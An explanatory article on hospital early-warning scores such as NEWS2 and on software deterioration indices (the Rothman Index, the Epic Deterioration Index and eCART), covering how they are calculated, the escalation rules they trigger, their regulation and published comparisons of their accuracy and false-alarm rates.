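# Early-warning scores and deterioration indices as triggers for rapid response in hospitals

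## What is an early-warning score, and how is it meant to summon help?

An early-warning score is a number that hospital staff compute from a patient's vital signs, such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure. In most systems the number rises as the patient gets sicker. When it reaches a set level, the trigger threshold, the hospital's protocol requires staff to repeat the measurements sooner, fetch a doctor, or bring a team with intensive care skills to the ward. Clinicians call this escalation. The standard adult score in England's National Health Service (NHS) is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out on a paper chart. Many American hospitals instead use a deterioration index, which software computes from the electronic health record. Both are meant to identify patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse, while treatment can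 still help.

### Why hospitals began to score vital signs

Intensive care patients have continuous monitors and a nurse close by. On a general ward, one nurse looks after many patients and measures their vital signs a few times a day, so a patient can deteriorate unnoticed between rounds, or have a series of slightly abnormal readings that different people take and nobody connects.

Abnormal physiology frequently precedes cardiac arrest, unplanned admission to intensive care and unexpected death, according to *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, an observational study of emergency team calls. In the machine-learning study *Prediction of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit*, patients who went on to arrest had, on average over 24 hours of monitoring, a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) 12 mmHg lower than other patients, an oxygen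 saturation 1.5% lower and a resting heart rate 9 beats a minute faster. Their readings worsened in the last several hours, although the researchers could not say exactly when the decline began. These patients were already in intensive care, so the figures may not apply to wards. Still, none of these average differences would alarm anyone on its own, which is a good part of the case for adding readings together.

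The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the report that sets out the current score, cites surveys linking about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK to poor monitoring. The College, a professional body for hospital doctors, attributes other preventable deaths to a response that was too slow, led by staff who were too junior, or delivered in the wrong setting.

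All this evidence was gathered by working backwards from bad outcomes. It shows that most arrests follow abnormal readings, but not how many abnormal readings lead to an arrest. On a ward full of sick people, very few abnormal readings do.

### The two halves of a rapid response system

In a hospital's rapid response system, ward staff detect that a patient is deteriorating and call for help, and a team comes. Researchers call the staff's part the afferent limb and the team the efferent limb. The terms come from physiology, where afferent nerves carry signals to the brain and efferent nerves carry commands away from it.

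The idea for rapid response systems began with "Critical Care Without Walls", a paper by the Australian intensive care specialist Ken Hillman. According to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, Hillman argued that critical care should be available throughout a hospital. The systematic review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* places the first medical emergency team at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989, where it supplemented or replaced the cardiac arrest team. Other accounts date the first systems to the mid-1990s. American hospitals followed with rapid response teams, British ones with critical care outreach services and Canadian ones with critical care response teams. In 2006 specialists merged these models into a single concept and added two further limbs, one to administer the system and one to improve its quality.

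Rapid response and outreach teams are often led by nurses, while doctors lead medical emergency teams, according to the Korean study *A physician-led medical emergency team increases the rate of medical interventions*. At the bedside, the responders may prescribe treatment, secure the airway, place a central venous line or begin intensive care before the patient is moved. Trials have given conflicting results on whether these teams save lives.

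### One extreme reading, or the sum of several

The afferent limb needs a rule for when to call. The simplest is a list of single-parameter criteria, where the nurse calls if any one reading passes its limit. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* describes a Canadian teaching ward that used seven such criteria. Nurses telephoned the senior resident for a temperature below 35.5°C or above 39.5°C, a systolic pressure below 100 or above 200 mmHg, fewer than 10 or more than 30 breaths a minute, a pulse below 40 or above 120, under 500 mL of urine in 24 hours, a reduced or altered level of consciousness, or "serious concern". Nurses can use such a list without arithmetic, and the last criterion lets them call without any measurement.

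An aggregate score assigns points to each reading according to how far it is from normal, and the nurse adds them up. Several moderate abnormalities can then trigger a call even if none would justify one alone. NEWS2 gives up to 3 points for each of six measurements and 2 for extra oxygen, so the maximum is 20. A patient can reach 12, well into the emergency range, without scoring 3 on any measurement. The College uses this example to argue against single-parameter lists. It also cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which NEWS discriminated well, while 44 sets of single-parameter criteria produced high call rates.

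Some hospitals have no numerical rule. The *National Survey* asked how staff in 62 Spanish hospitals approach deteriorating patients outside intensive care. Of these hospitals, 43 relied on professional judgement to recognise abnormality and 12 used a standard score. Only 31 measured respiratory rate, which NEWS2 requires, so the other half could not have calculated a full NEWS2 score.

### From local scores to a national one

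Hospitals have used early-warning scores since the 1990s, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. For most of that time, the scores varied slightly because local charts measured different things, weighted them differently and often included untested changes to a published score. The same patient could therefore get a different score in another hospital, or even on another ward.

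Three British reports in 2007 addressed how hospitals monitor patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, recommended six routine measurements and a response graded as low, medium or high. A national inquiry into patient deaths recommended a monitoring plan for every patient. The Royal College of Physicians' Acute Medicine Task Force went furthest and called for one score across the NHS. The College then convened a group to design it, and published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012.

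The designers took NICE's six measurements, added 2 points for supplemental oxygen, and set the weights by comparing existing scores and using their own clinical opinion. They worried that an overly sensitive score would overwhelm the responding teams and cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond less because they receive many alerts that need no action. They also worried that an insensitive score would fail to summon help when patients needed it.

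Before the launch, members of the group tested NEWS against 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 patient episodes, and it best predicted cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care admission or death within 24 hours. The test had two weaknesses. The Royal College of Physicians describes the database as the one used both to develop and to evaluate the score, which tends to make a score look more accurate than it is. The College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) also declared a financial interest, as the wife of Professor Gary Smith, a member of the group, held a minority share in the company that had co-developed the system for collecting those vital signs. Other researchers have since tested NEWS in other hospitals and countries.

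NEWS2 followed in December 2017. It kept the basic scoring but made new confusion worth 3 points, put more emphasis on sepsis (life-threatening organ damage from the body's response to infection), and added a second oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease makes too much oxygen dangerous. NHS England endorsed it and set out to standardise its use in hospitals and ambulances during 2018/19. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues) dates the mandate to use it for all adults in acute hospitals to 2019.

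NEWS2 is still the latest version on the Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* web page, and the College warns clinicians not to use the archived 2012 report in practice. The guidance on the response, however, has changed since 2017.

### The NEWS2 scoring table

The nurse finds each reading in its row, notes the points at the top of the column and adds them up. The columns on the left are for readings that are too low, and those on the right are mostly for readings that are too high.

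| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (breaths per minute) | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen | | Oxygen | | Air | | | |
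| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | New confusion, or responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or below | | 35.1 to 36.0 | 36.1 to 38.0 | 38.1 to 39.0 | 39.1 or above | |

Staff use one oxygen saturation scale for each patient, and for most patients that is Scale 1.

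High blood pressure scores 0 until it reaches 220, because in acute illness a low or falling pressure is the more worrying sign. An alert patient scores 0 for consciousness, and any other patient scores 3. If staff cannot tell whether confusion is new, the College wants them to assume that it is.

The score also gives 2 points for any supplemental oxygen, whether at low flow through the nose or through a high-flow mask, so a patient whose lungs are failing can need more and more oxygen while the total hardly changes. This problem became clear with COVID-19, and the College now advises that any increase in a COVID-19 patient's oxygen requirement should prompt a call, with observations at least hourly until a clinician has reviewed the patient.

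The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) advises staff who lack the equipment to take a reading to calculate the total anyway, mark it as incomplete, and be more ready to call for help. If they have the equipment but cannot get a reading, they should respond immediately.

### Who must come, and how soon

The total determines how often staff repeat the observations and who assesses the patient. The table combines the 2017 response chart with the time limits the College added in March 2020 for scores that are new for the patient.

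| Score | Observations repeated | Who assesses the patient | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody extra | – |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate | No limit set |
| 3 in any one measurement | At least hourly | The patient's medical team, usually a ward doctor | Urgently, no limit set |
| 5 or 6 | At least hourly | A clinician competent in acute illness, usually a ward doctor or acute team nurse | Within 60 minutes |
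| 7 or more | Continuously (2017); every 30 minutes at first (2020) | A team with critical care and advanced airway skills (2017); a competent clinician whom the hospital designates (2020) | Within 30 minutes, with senior review within 60 if there is no improvement |

In the 2012 version, a score of 3 on a single measurement was treated as seriously as a total of 5. The College downgraded it after an analysis of a large patient dataset found that calling for help at a single 3, compared with calling at a total of 5, would raise workload by 40% and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. A single 3 still requires an urgent review by a ward doctor.

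The two documents differ slightly on scores of 7 or more. The 2017 chart calls for an emergency team and for the nurse to inform a doctor of at least specialist registrar grade (a senior trainee). The 2020 guidance sets more exact time limits but lets each hospital decide who responds, and the first to arrive may be a ward doctor. It also replaces "continuous" monitoring, which few general wards can provide, with a full set of observations every half hour.

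Local policy sets the remaining details. *Observations and Escalation Policy for Adult Patients* (Simpson and Simpson, 2025), which covers the Sherwood Forest hospitals in Nottinghamshire, defines "continuous" as a full set of observations at least every 30 minutes. Above a score of 5, a registered nurse must take the observations rather than delegate them to a support worker. A patient who deteriorates to 5 or 6 goes on the critical care outreach team's electronic list, and at 7 or more the nurse also pages the team. For a new score of 7, the policy also provides for an emergency call to an acute response team, which includes the on-call medical and anaesthetic registrars. That team covers only the trust's main site, King's Mill, and the two smaller hospitals follow separate flowcharts.

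The College treats the score as an aid to judgement at every level. Staff who are worried about a patient should escalate care regardless of the score. Staff who think the score overstates the danger should discuss this with a more senior clinician and record any reason for not acting.

### A worked patient

For example, a patient on supplemental oxygen is awake and talking. The nurse records a respiratory rate of 22, an oxygen saturation of 94%, a systolic pressure of 108, a pulse of 96 and a temperature of 37.8°C.

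| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory rate 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation 94% (Scale 1) | 1 |
| On oxygen | 2 |
| Systolic pressure 108 | 1 |
| Pulse 96 | 1 |
| Alert | 0 |
| Temperature 37.8°C | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** |

If the score is new, a competent clinician should be at the bedside within 30 minutes and the nurse should repeat the observations every half hour. If the patient does not improve, a senior clinician has to see them within the hour.

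Under NEWS2 this patient is in the highest risk category, although no single reading scores 3. On the Canadian ward, none of these vital signs would have met a calling criterion, because the blood pressure is above 100, the pulse below 120 and the breathing rate well under 30. A nurse there could have called for help only out of serious concern or because of the urine output.

The total is also sensitive to small differences in the readings. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths a minute instead of 22, the respiratory rate would have scored 0 and the total would have been 5. That would have changed the response from an emergency to an urgent review and doubled the time allowed for assessment to an hour. A pulse of 90 instead of 96 would have made the total 6, with the same effect. Respiratory rate is the reading that staff most often have to take by eye, with a watch.

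### Whom the score does not cover

The College designed NEWS2 for people aged 16 or over. Children's normal values differ with age and their bodies respond differently to illness, so paediatric wards use separate scores. Pregnancy also alters normal physiology. The 2017 report recommends against using NEWS2 in pregnant women, yet its appendix of frequently asked questions permits it up to 20 weeks and calls for a maternity score after that. NICE's sepsis guidance extends the exclusion to women who have recently been pregnant, as Clinical Services Journal's *Updated NICE guidance on sepsis* reports. The question is open in Scotland, where a scoping report by the guideline body SIGN (2026) recorded the view that obstetric staff may strongly want guidance that covers their patients.

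Spinal cord injury, particularly high on the cord, disrupts the nerves that regulate pulse, temperature and blood pressure, so the score can be falsely high or falsely low. When a patient is near the end of life, clinicians may decide with the patient or family to stop scoring. Outside hospital, the score still helps staff describe how ill someone is, but the College has set no thresholds for action there.

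### Measuring whether the alarm is right

*Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, a 2026 study, describes NEWS as a tool for predicting death within 24 hours. That outcome is a proxy for whether a patient needs attention now, which is what clinicians want to know. Researchers judge such predictions mainly by sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients whom the score flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate.

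Pankhurst and colleagues measured the sensitivity and positive predictive value of NEWS2 at a large hospital in Birmingham. They took each patient's first score of the day and looked for death or unplanned intensive care admission in the next 24 hours, excluding patients with a decision against resuscitation. At a threshold of 5, the score flagged 46% of the patients who had one of these outcomes (a sensitivity of 0.46). Staff would have had to evaluate 52 flagged patients to find one who had such an outcome, a positive predictive value of about 2%.

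Only 0.22% of the scores preceded an event, while 5.3% reached the threshold, so about 96 in 100 alarms would have been false even if the score had caught every event. A low positive predictive value partly reflects how rare the outcome is on the ward, and raising the threshold to improve it means missing more of the patients who deteriorate. Good care also adds to the count of false alarms, because a patient treated in time may avoid death or intensive care, and the alarm that prompted the treatment is then counted as false.

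A third term, failure to rescue, means death after a complication that the patient might have survived with timely treatment. Early-warning scores and rapid response teams exist to prevent it. It also serves as a measure of hospital quality, calculated as the share of patients with a complication, usually after surgery, who die. Even good surgeons have patients who bleed or develop infections, so the measure depends on what happens afterward on the ward. *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration* describes rapid response systems as the safety net for these patients. The system can fail at any step, since a nurse may not take the reading, or may take it and call nobody, and a team that is called may come too late.

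## How do the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index calculate risk?

Deterioration index software recalculates a patient's score through the day from data that staff have already entered in the electronic record. The Rothman Index adds up separate risks that its developers estimated from deaths in the year after discharge, and they published their method. The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) is a statistical model of emergencies during the hospital stay. Epic, which supplies the EDI with its record system, has disclosed much less about how the index works.

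### Turning a reading into a risk

A fast pulse, a raised creatinine (a blood marker of failing kidneys) and difficulty swallowing have no common unit. Designers of bedside scores combine such signs by assigning points, largely based on expert opinion. Rothman, Rothman and Solinger (2013), in *Placing clinical variables on a common linear scale of empirically based risk*, used the risk of death as the common unit. They matched 42,302 admissions to Sarasota Memorial, an 805-bed community hospital in Florida, with federal death records. They named the resulting index after Florence A. Rothman, whose death had prompted the research.

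For each value of a variable, such as each pulse rate, they calculated the share of patients who left hospital with that value and died within a year. They then found the value with the lowest mortality and subtracted it from all the others:

Excess risk of a value = one-year mortality at that value − lowest one-year mortality at any value of the same variable

Nursing assessments are scored as either pass or fail. In a hypothetical example, if 5% of patients who pass an assessment die within a year and 20% of those who fail it do, failing adds 15 percentage points of excess risk.

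The developers used deaths in the year after discharge because too few patients die in hospital to give a reliable death rate for every value. The index therefore assumes that readings that predict death within a year also predict death in hospital. To check this, the developers compared their curves with a second set linking readings at admission to deaths in hospital. The correlations were 0.92 for creatinine and for heart rate, and 0.89 for the 12 nursing assessments. The food assessment fitted worst, as failing it carried a proportionately much greater risk after discharge than in hospital. The developers suggest this is because a hospital can feed a patient by tube or drip, which is seldom possible at home.

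The curves show differences in risk that bedside scores do not. Excess risk was lowest, under 4%, at a pulse of 47 to 74, and exceeded 15% as the pulse approached 100. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older bedside score, gives no points for a pulse between 50 and 100.

Adding the risks together is the weaker step. Rothman and colleagues analysed each variable on its own, so if two variables reflect the same illness, the sum counts it twice. They replied that the correlations between pairs were very low, which was true of most pairs, but the neurological and fall-risk assessments correlated at 0.5. They also acknowledge that they did not analyse all the variables together. Some variables overlap by definition, such as a patient's pulse, which counts once as a number and again in the cardiac assessment, which requires a rate between 60 and 100.

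Even so, a crude sum of heart rate, creatinine and the 12 assessments was higher, on average, for patients with worse outcomes. It averaged 7.5 for those who went home, 24.2 for those who went to a skilled nursing facility, 36.3 for those who went to a hospice and 42.4 for those who died. Both Rothmans worked for PeraHealth, the company that sold the index and helped to fund the study, although the paper declares no competing interests.

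### The 26 inputs

The full Rothman Index uses 26 inputs. *Measuring the modified early warning score and the Rothman Index* (Finlay, Rothman and Smith, 2014) gives the relative contribution of each group of inputs. The grouping in the table follows *Differences in the Rothman Index Score in Evolving Emergent Events* (Cardenas, 2018), a nursing doctoral project at a hospital that uses the index.

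| Group | Inputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Heart rate, respiratory rate, systolic and diastolic pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation | 35% |
| Nursing assessments | Neurological, respiratory, cardiac, circulation in the limbs, food, digestive, urinary, skin, movement, psychosocial, fall risk; the Braden score for pressure ulcers; heart rhythm | 34% |
| Laboratory results | Sodium, potassium, chloride, creatinine, blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, white cell count | 31% |

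The nursing assessments come from a head-to-toe examination, done once a shift, in which a nurse records whether each body system meets a written standard. To meet the standard for food, the patient must chew and swallow without difficulty and eat more than half of the meals. Pain was among the 12 assessments in the 2013 study but is not in the full index. Cardenas reports that pain was the only assessment that did not predict death in an earlier study by the developers.

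Finlay and colleagues compared observations from the last 24 hours of life with all others, using 32,472 patient visits to a Pennsylvania hospital. Patients failed the neurological standard in 91% of the observations close to death and 39% of the rest. They failed the food standard in 81% and 28%. The average temperature was the same in both groups. However, the researchers did not exclude expected deaths, so some of this contrast comes from patients who staff already knew were dying and who had stopped eating for that reason. Two of the three researchers were employees and shareholders of PeraHealth.

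Edelson, Churpek and colleagues point out in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* that the Rothman Index, unlike NEWS2, has no input for supplemental oxygen. Needing more and more oxygen to keep the same saturation therefore doesn't by itself lower a patient's score.

The software recalculates the index at each new observation. Laboratory results count at full weight for 24 hours and half weight for the next 24, after which the software excludes them. Nursing assessments can be a shift old, so late charting delays updates to about a third of the score.

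### The scale and the falling line

The Rothman Index starts at 100, when every input is at its lowest-risk value, and falls to as low as −91 as risk increases. According to the developers, whose account Cardenas summarises, most patients score about 85 on admission. Patients discharged to a skilled nursing facility typically score 65, and staff may consider intensive care at a score of 40. Zero is usually the lowest score on an ordinary ward, and negative scores occur in intensive care.

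Because the Rothman Index's weights come from deaths within a year, a low score can reflect long-standing frailty as well as sudden illness. Someone who has not walked unaided for years fails the movement assessment on every shift. A patient who has been at 55 all week may be in less danger than one who has dropped from 85 to 60 since yesterday.

For this reason the developers intended clinicians to read the index as a line on a graph. At Cardenas's hospital, the graph's background is blue from 100 to 65, yellow from 65 to 40 and red below 40. Staff can see all the ward's patients on a central screen, or one patient at any workstation. The calculation uses only current values, so clinicians have to notice the trend themselves unless the hospital adds an alert for it. In the children's version, PeraHealth's standard alerts include one for a fall of 30% or more within 24 hours.

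Cardenas reviewed the earlier scores of 75 ward patients who had a rapid response call or a resuscitation. Their scores were significantly lower at the event than on admission, or 48 or 24 hours before it. The drop was similar in size for those who died and those who lived. Because she studied only patients who had emergencies, her data cannot be used to work out how often scores drop this much without the patient coming to harm.

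Some hospitals also use the Rothman Index for patients who are getting better. Staff at Mission Hospital in North Carolina use bands of the score to decide whether to move patients to a less intensive level of care or discharge them, according to *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care*.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe the EDI as an ordinal logistic regression that uses 31 measures from the patient's record to predict a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death during the hospital stay. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and on this index a higher score means a sicker patient.

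Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped function. The ordinal form handles outcomes that have an order of severity. In its standard version the probability of an outcome at least as severe as level *j* is:

P(level *j* or worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₁x₃₁ − c_j))

The x's are the patient's measurements, the b's are the coefficients, and c_j is the cut-off for level j. A regression estimates all its coefficients together, so unlike the Rothman method, it accounts for overlap between inputs. A reader who had the b's and c's could recompute any patient's risk.

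*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a study from Michigan Medicine, a hospital system that uses the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), found that Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training procedures public. According to Edelson and colleagues, no journal had published a study of the EDI's development by October 2024. Most of what outsiders know comes from hospitals that bought the product and tested it on their own patients.

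This also makes it hard to tell how much of the EDI depends on nurses. Gallo and colleagues say that such models use vital signs, diagnoses, laboratory results and nursing flowsheets, but they do not list the EDI's 31 measures. Nurses enter the vital signs on most wards, so their work certainly affects the score. For the Rothman Index, one can also identify entries that record a nurse's judgement, such as whether a patient's behaviour suits the situation.

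The outcome a model is trained to predict also affects its scores. Rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, unlike deaths, are partly staff decisions. If a model is trained on them, its predictions partly reflect when clinicians tend to act, including any habit of calling late or of calling sooner for some patients than for others.

### Choosing the threshold

Unlike NEWS2, the EDI and the Rothman Index have no national thresholds. Hospitals choose their own, and the choice determines how many patients the score flags.

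Stanford Hospital in California tested the EDI on 6,232 of its patients to see how well it predicted events 6 to 18 hours ahead. The hospital chose a threshold of 65, at which sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. It accepted missing many patients in order to have fewer alarms.

Edelson and colleagues studied 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. They set thresholds for the EDI and the Rothman Index at the scores that best matched NEWS scores of 5 and 7.

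| Threshold | Matched to | Admissions with at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| EDI 41 | NEWS 5 | 33.5% |
| EDI 54 | NEWS 7 | 10.5% |
| Rothman Index 41 | NEWS 5 | 21.0% |
| Rothman Index 24 | NEWS 7 | 8.0% |

At Stanford's threshold of 65, the EDI would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations at Yale. Finlay and colleagues, who were predicting only death, looked for the Rothman Index score equivalent to a MEWS of 4 and got 16 or 30, depending on whether they held sensitivity or positive predictive value constant. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome and which hospital it was based on.

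### From the number to a person

The least intrusive way to give staff a score is to display it. The Rothman Index appears as a tab in each patient's record, and most hospitals that use it also show it on a large screen at the nurses' station, according to PSQH's *Declining Patients Get Attention Faster; Nurses Work Smarter*, a trade-press article. A coloured flag in a column of the patient list is another such display. Staff must decide for themselves whether to act on what a display shows, and a busy nurse may not look at it.

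A pop-up alert interrupts the person using the record, who must respond to it. A phone message also reaches staff who are away from the computer. Stanford combines these with a column flag. When a patient crosses the threshold, the nurse and the resident doctors receive a phone message giving a 1 in 5 risk of a rapid response call or an intensive care transfer. Under Stanford's workflow sheet, two nurses then assess the patient and check the alert before the patient's nurse talks to the doctors. In this short conversation, called a huddle, the nurse raises any concerns and the doctors suggest a likely cause. The doctors can order treatment, call a consultant, move the patient to a higher level of care or discuss the goals of care with the family. Both the nurse and the doctors record the result in a pop-up, which returns every 24 hours while the score still flags the patient.

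The Stanford protocol requires a conversation but, as Gallo and colleagues stress, no specific clinical action. NEWS2 is more prescriptive because it sets time limits for assessment. But the Stanford message goes to the nurse and doctor together, so the nurse no longer has to decide alone whether to call the doctor.

Other hospitals send the notice straight to the response team, without waiting for the ward to call:

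- At Yale New Haven Hospital, a team of nurses trained in critical care receives Rothman Index alerts on their phones. They read the record, see the patient if they think it necessary, and work with the ward nurse, as *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*, a systematic review, describes.
- Duke University Hospital uses its own model to page the charge nurse of its response team with the patient's bed number and risk category. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, DIHI, counts 3,966 notices over 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay.
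- Danesh (2019) studied response-team nurses who used an embedded score to choose which patients to visit, and found an association with fewer unplanned transfers to intensive care.

With this route, the ward nurse can no longer hold back a call. The response nurse decides whether anyone goes to the bedside, and usually knows the patient only from the record. The ward nurse can still call the team when the score is low.

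At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses working remotely first review the charts of flagged patients and contact the hospital's response-team nurse if needed. That nurse then decides the next steps with the bedside team, according to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The remote reviewers can stop a false alarm before it reaches the ward, but they cannot see the patient, and a poorly kept chart may mislead them and skew the software's score.

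### Regulation in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration included early-warning software among the medical devices it regulates in its September 2022 guidance on decision-support software. According to Edelson and colleagues, the agency considers software a device if it uses data from patient records "to identify signs of patient deterioration and alert" a health professional.

When Edelson and Matthew Churpek's paper came out in October 2024, the FDA had cleared only two early-warning scores that use artificial intelligence: the Rothman Index, for which PeraHealth announced clearance in May 2018, and eCART, a machine-learning index. The EDI had no clearance, although it was the most widely available of the three, and Epic's record system covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022. Edelson and Churpek receive patent royalties from eCART, and Edelson has equity in the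 company behind it, so the contrast favors their product.

FDA clearance is also a limited test, because the 510(k) route that PeraHealth used requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Edelson and colleagues cite critics who object that the earlier device need not use artificial intelligence and that the FDA does not require peer-reviewed evidence about the model. In the Yale comparison, the cleared Rothman Index did no better than NEWS.

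## How accurate are the scores, and how many of their alarms are false?

The EDI and the Rothman Index use laboratory results and other data that NEWS does not, but in the largest published study of the two, neither was more accurate than NEWS. Most alarms from every score in that study were false. At thresholds that caught roughly half of the deteriorations, 83% to 94% of alarms were not followed by a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

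### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues compared the EDI, the Rothman Index, eCART, MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2 on medical and surgical wards at the seven Yale New Haven campuses between March 2019 and November 2023. They defined deterioration as death on the ward or direct transfer from it to intensive care, which happened in 16,693 admissions (4.6%). The hospitals' software had calculated the EDI and the Rothman Index at the time, and the researchers calculated the other four scores afterwards from the records. They compared all six whenever the EDI had produced a value.

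Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case that goes on to deteriorate above a randomly chosen case that does not. Random guessing would get an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would get 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital chooses, so the researchers also compared the scores at two thresholds. They set the lower one to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 and the higher one to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. Specificity is the share of cases without a deterioration that a score leaves unflagged.

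| Score | AUROC | Lower threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Higher threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 94 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 97 | 42.5% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 6 | 50.1% | 8.7% | 8 | 30.5% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 5 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 7 | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 41 | 51.2% | 6.9% | 24 | 27.9% | 16.6% |
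| EDI | 0.808 | 41 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 54 | 24.2% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 3 | 43.7% | 8.2% | 4 | 27.6% | 16.9% |

Of the three proprietary indices, only eCART beat NEWS. The EDI had a lower AUROC than NEWS at all seven campuses. The Rothman Index was level with NEWS overall, slightly ahead at three campuses and behind at three others. It came second to eCART at predicting death alone, which fits how its developers built it. The MEWS figures at the lower threshold slightly overstate its performance, because no whole-number MEWS threshold came close to 50% sensitivity, and a score that catches fewer deteriorating patients can more easily have a high proportion of correct alarms.

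eCART's advantage would matter in practice. At the lower threshold it flagged 41,540 fewer admissions than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. It is a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It also uses trends, such as the highest respiratory rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues think these trends reduce false alarms from patients whose readings are always abnormal, for example because of kidney failure. Even so, more than four in five of its alarms at the lower threshold were false. Four of the researchers, including the two who earn royalties from eCART, also wrote the paper on its development, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The result would be more convincing from a team with no stake in the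 product. The finding that NEWS beat the EDI is less open to this objection, since nobody on the team sells NEWS.

The study also reports lead time, the interval between the first alarm and the event. At the higher threshold, the median was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the EDI and 0 for the Rothman Index. The researchers entered zero hours for every event that a score missed, so the lead times largely reflect differences in sensitivity. The Rothman Index missed 52% of the events at this threshold, so its median had to be zero however early its other alarms came.

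### The Epic index in Minnesota and elsewhere

Some staff at Yale could see the EDI while they were treating the patients, but the University of Minnesota's health system switched the index on in 2020 without showing anyone its scores. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5 million of the Minnesota scores, for 13,737 patients at eight hospitals, three of them rural. The outcome was mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care or death.

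The index predicted events within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.759. At a threshold of 37.4, it caught half of the events, but only 2.1% of its alarms were correct, so a clinician would have to check 48 flagged scores to find one patient who deteriorated. When the researchers raised the threshold to 68.3 so that 10% of alarms were correct, the index caught only 7.9% of events. They called 10% the highest share of correct alarms the index could reasonably produce.

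Byrd and colleagues then compared sensitivity between groups of patients, using one threshold for everyone:

- Among American Indian or Alaska Native patients, sensitivity was 0.64 times that among White patients.
- Among Black patients it was 1.21 times that among White patients.
- Among patients under 60 it was 0.56 times that among older patients, although alarms for the younger group were right 1.56 times as often.
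- Among patients who chose not to state their ethnicity it was 0.76 times that of the comparison group, and theirs was the only group in which the AUROC was also lower.

The figure for American Indian or Alaska Native patients rests on only 33 admissions with a deterioration, and the researchers call the subgroup results exploratory. They add that the gap could come from differences in when hospitals move patients to intensive care rather than from the model. The age gap more likely comes from the index itself. According to *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (Leung, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), age commonly contributes to the EDI, so a younger patient probably needs worse readings to reach the same score.

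*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest pooled estimate, an AUROC of 0.79 across seven studies of the EDI with 542,983 patients. This is close to the 0.80 the review derived from Epic's own figures for three sites. Two-thirds of the patients come from the Yale study, and the Minnesota study is not included. Results for individual groups of patients ranged from 0.63, in a small COVID-19 cohort, to 0.85. The range is wide, so the average is a poor guide for any one hospital, and the review recommends that hospitals test the index on their own patients first.

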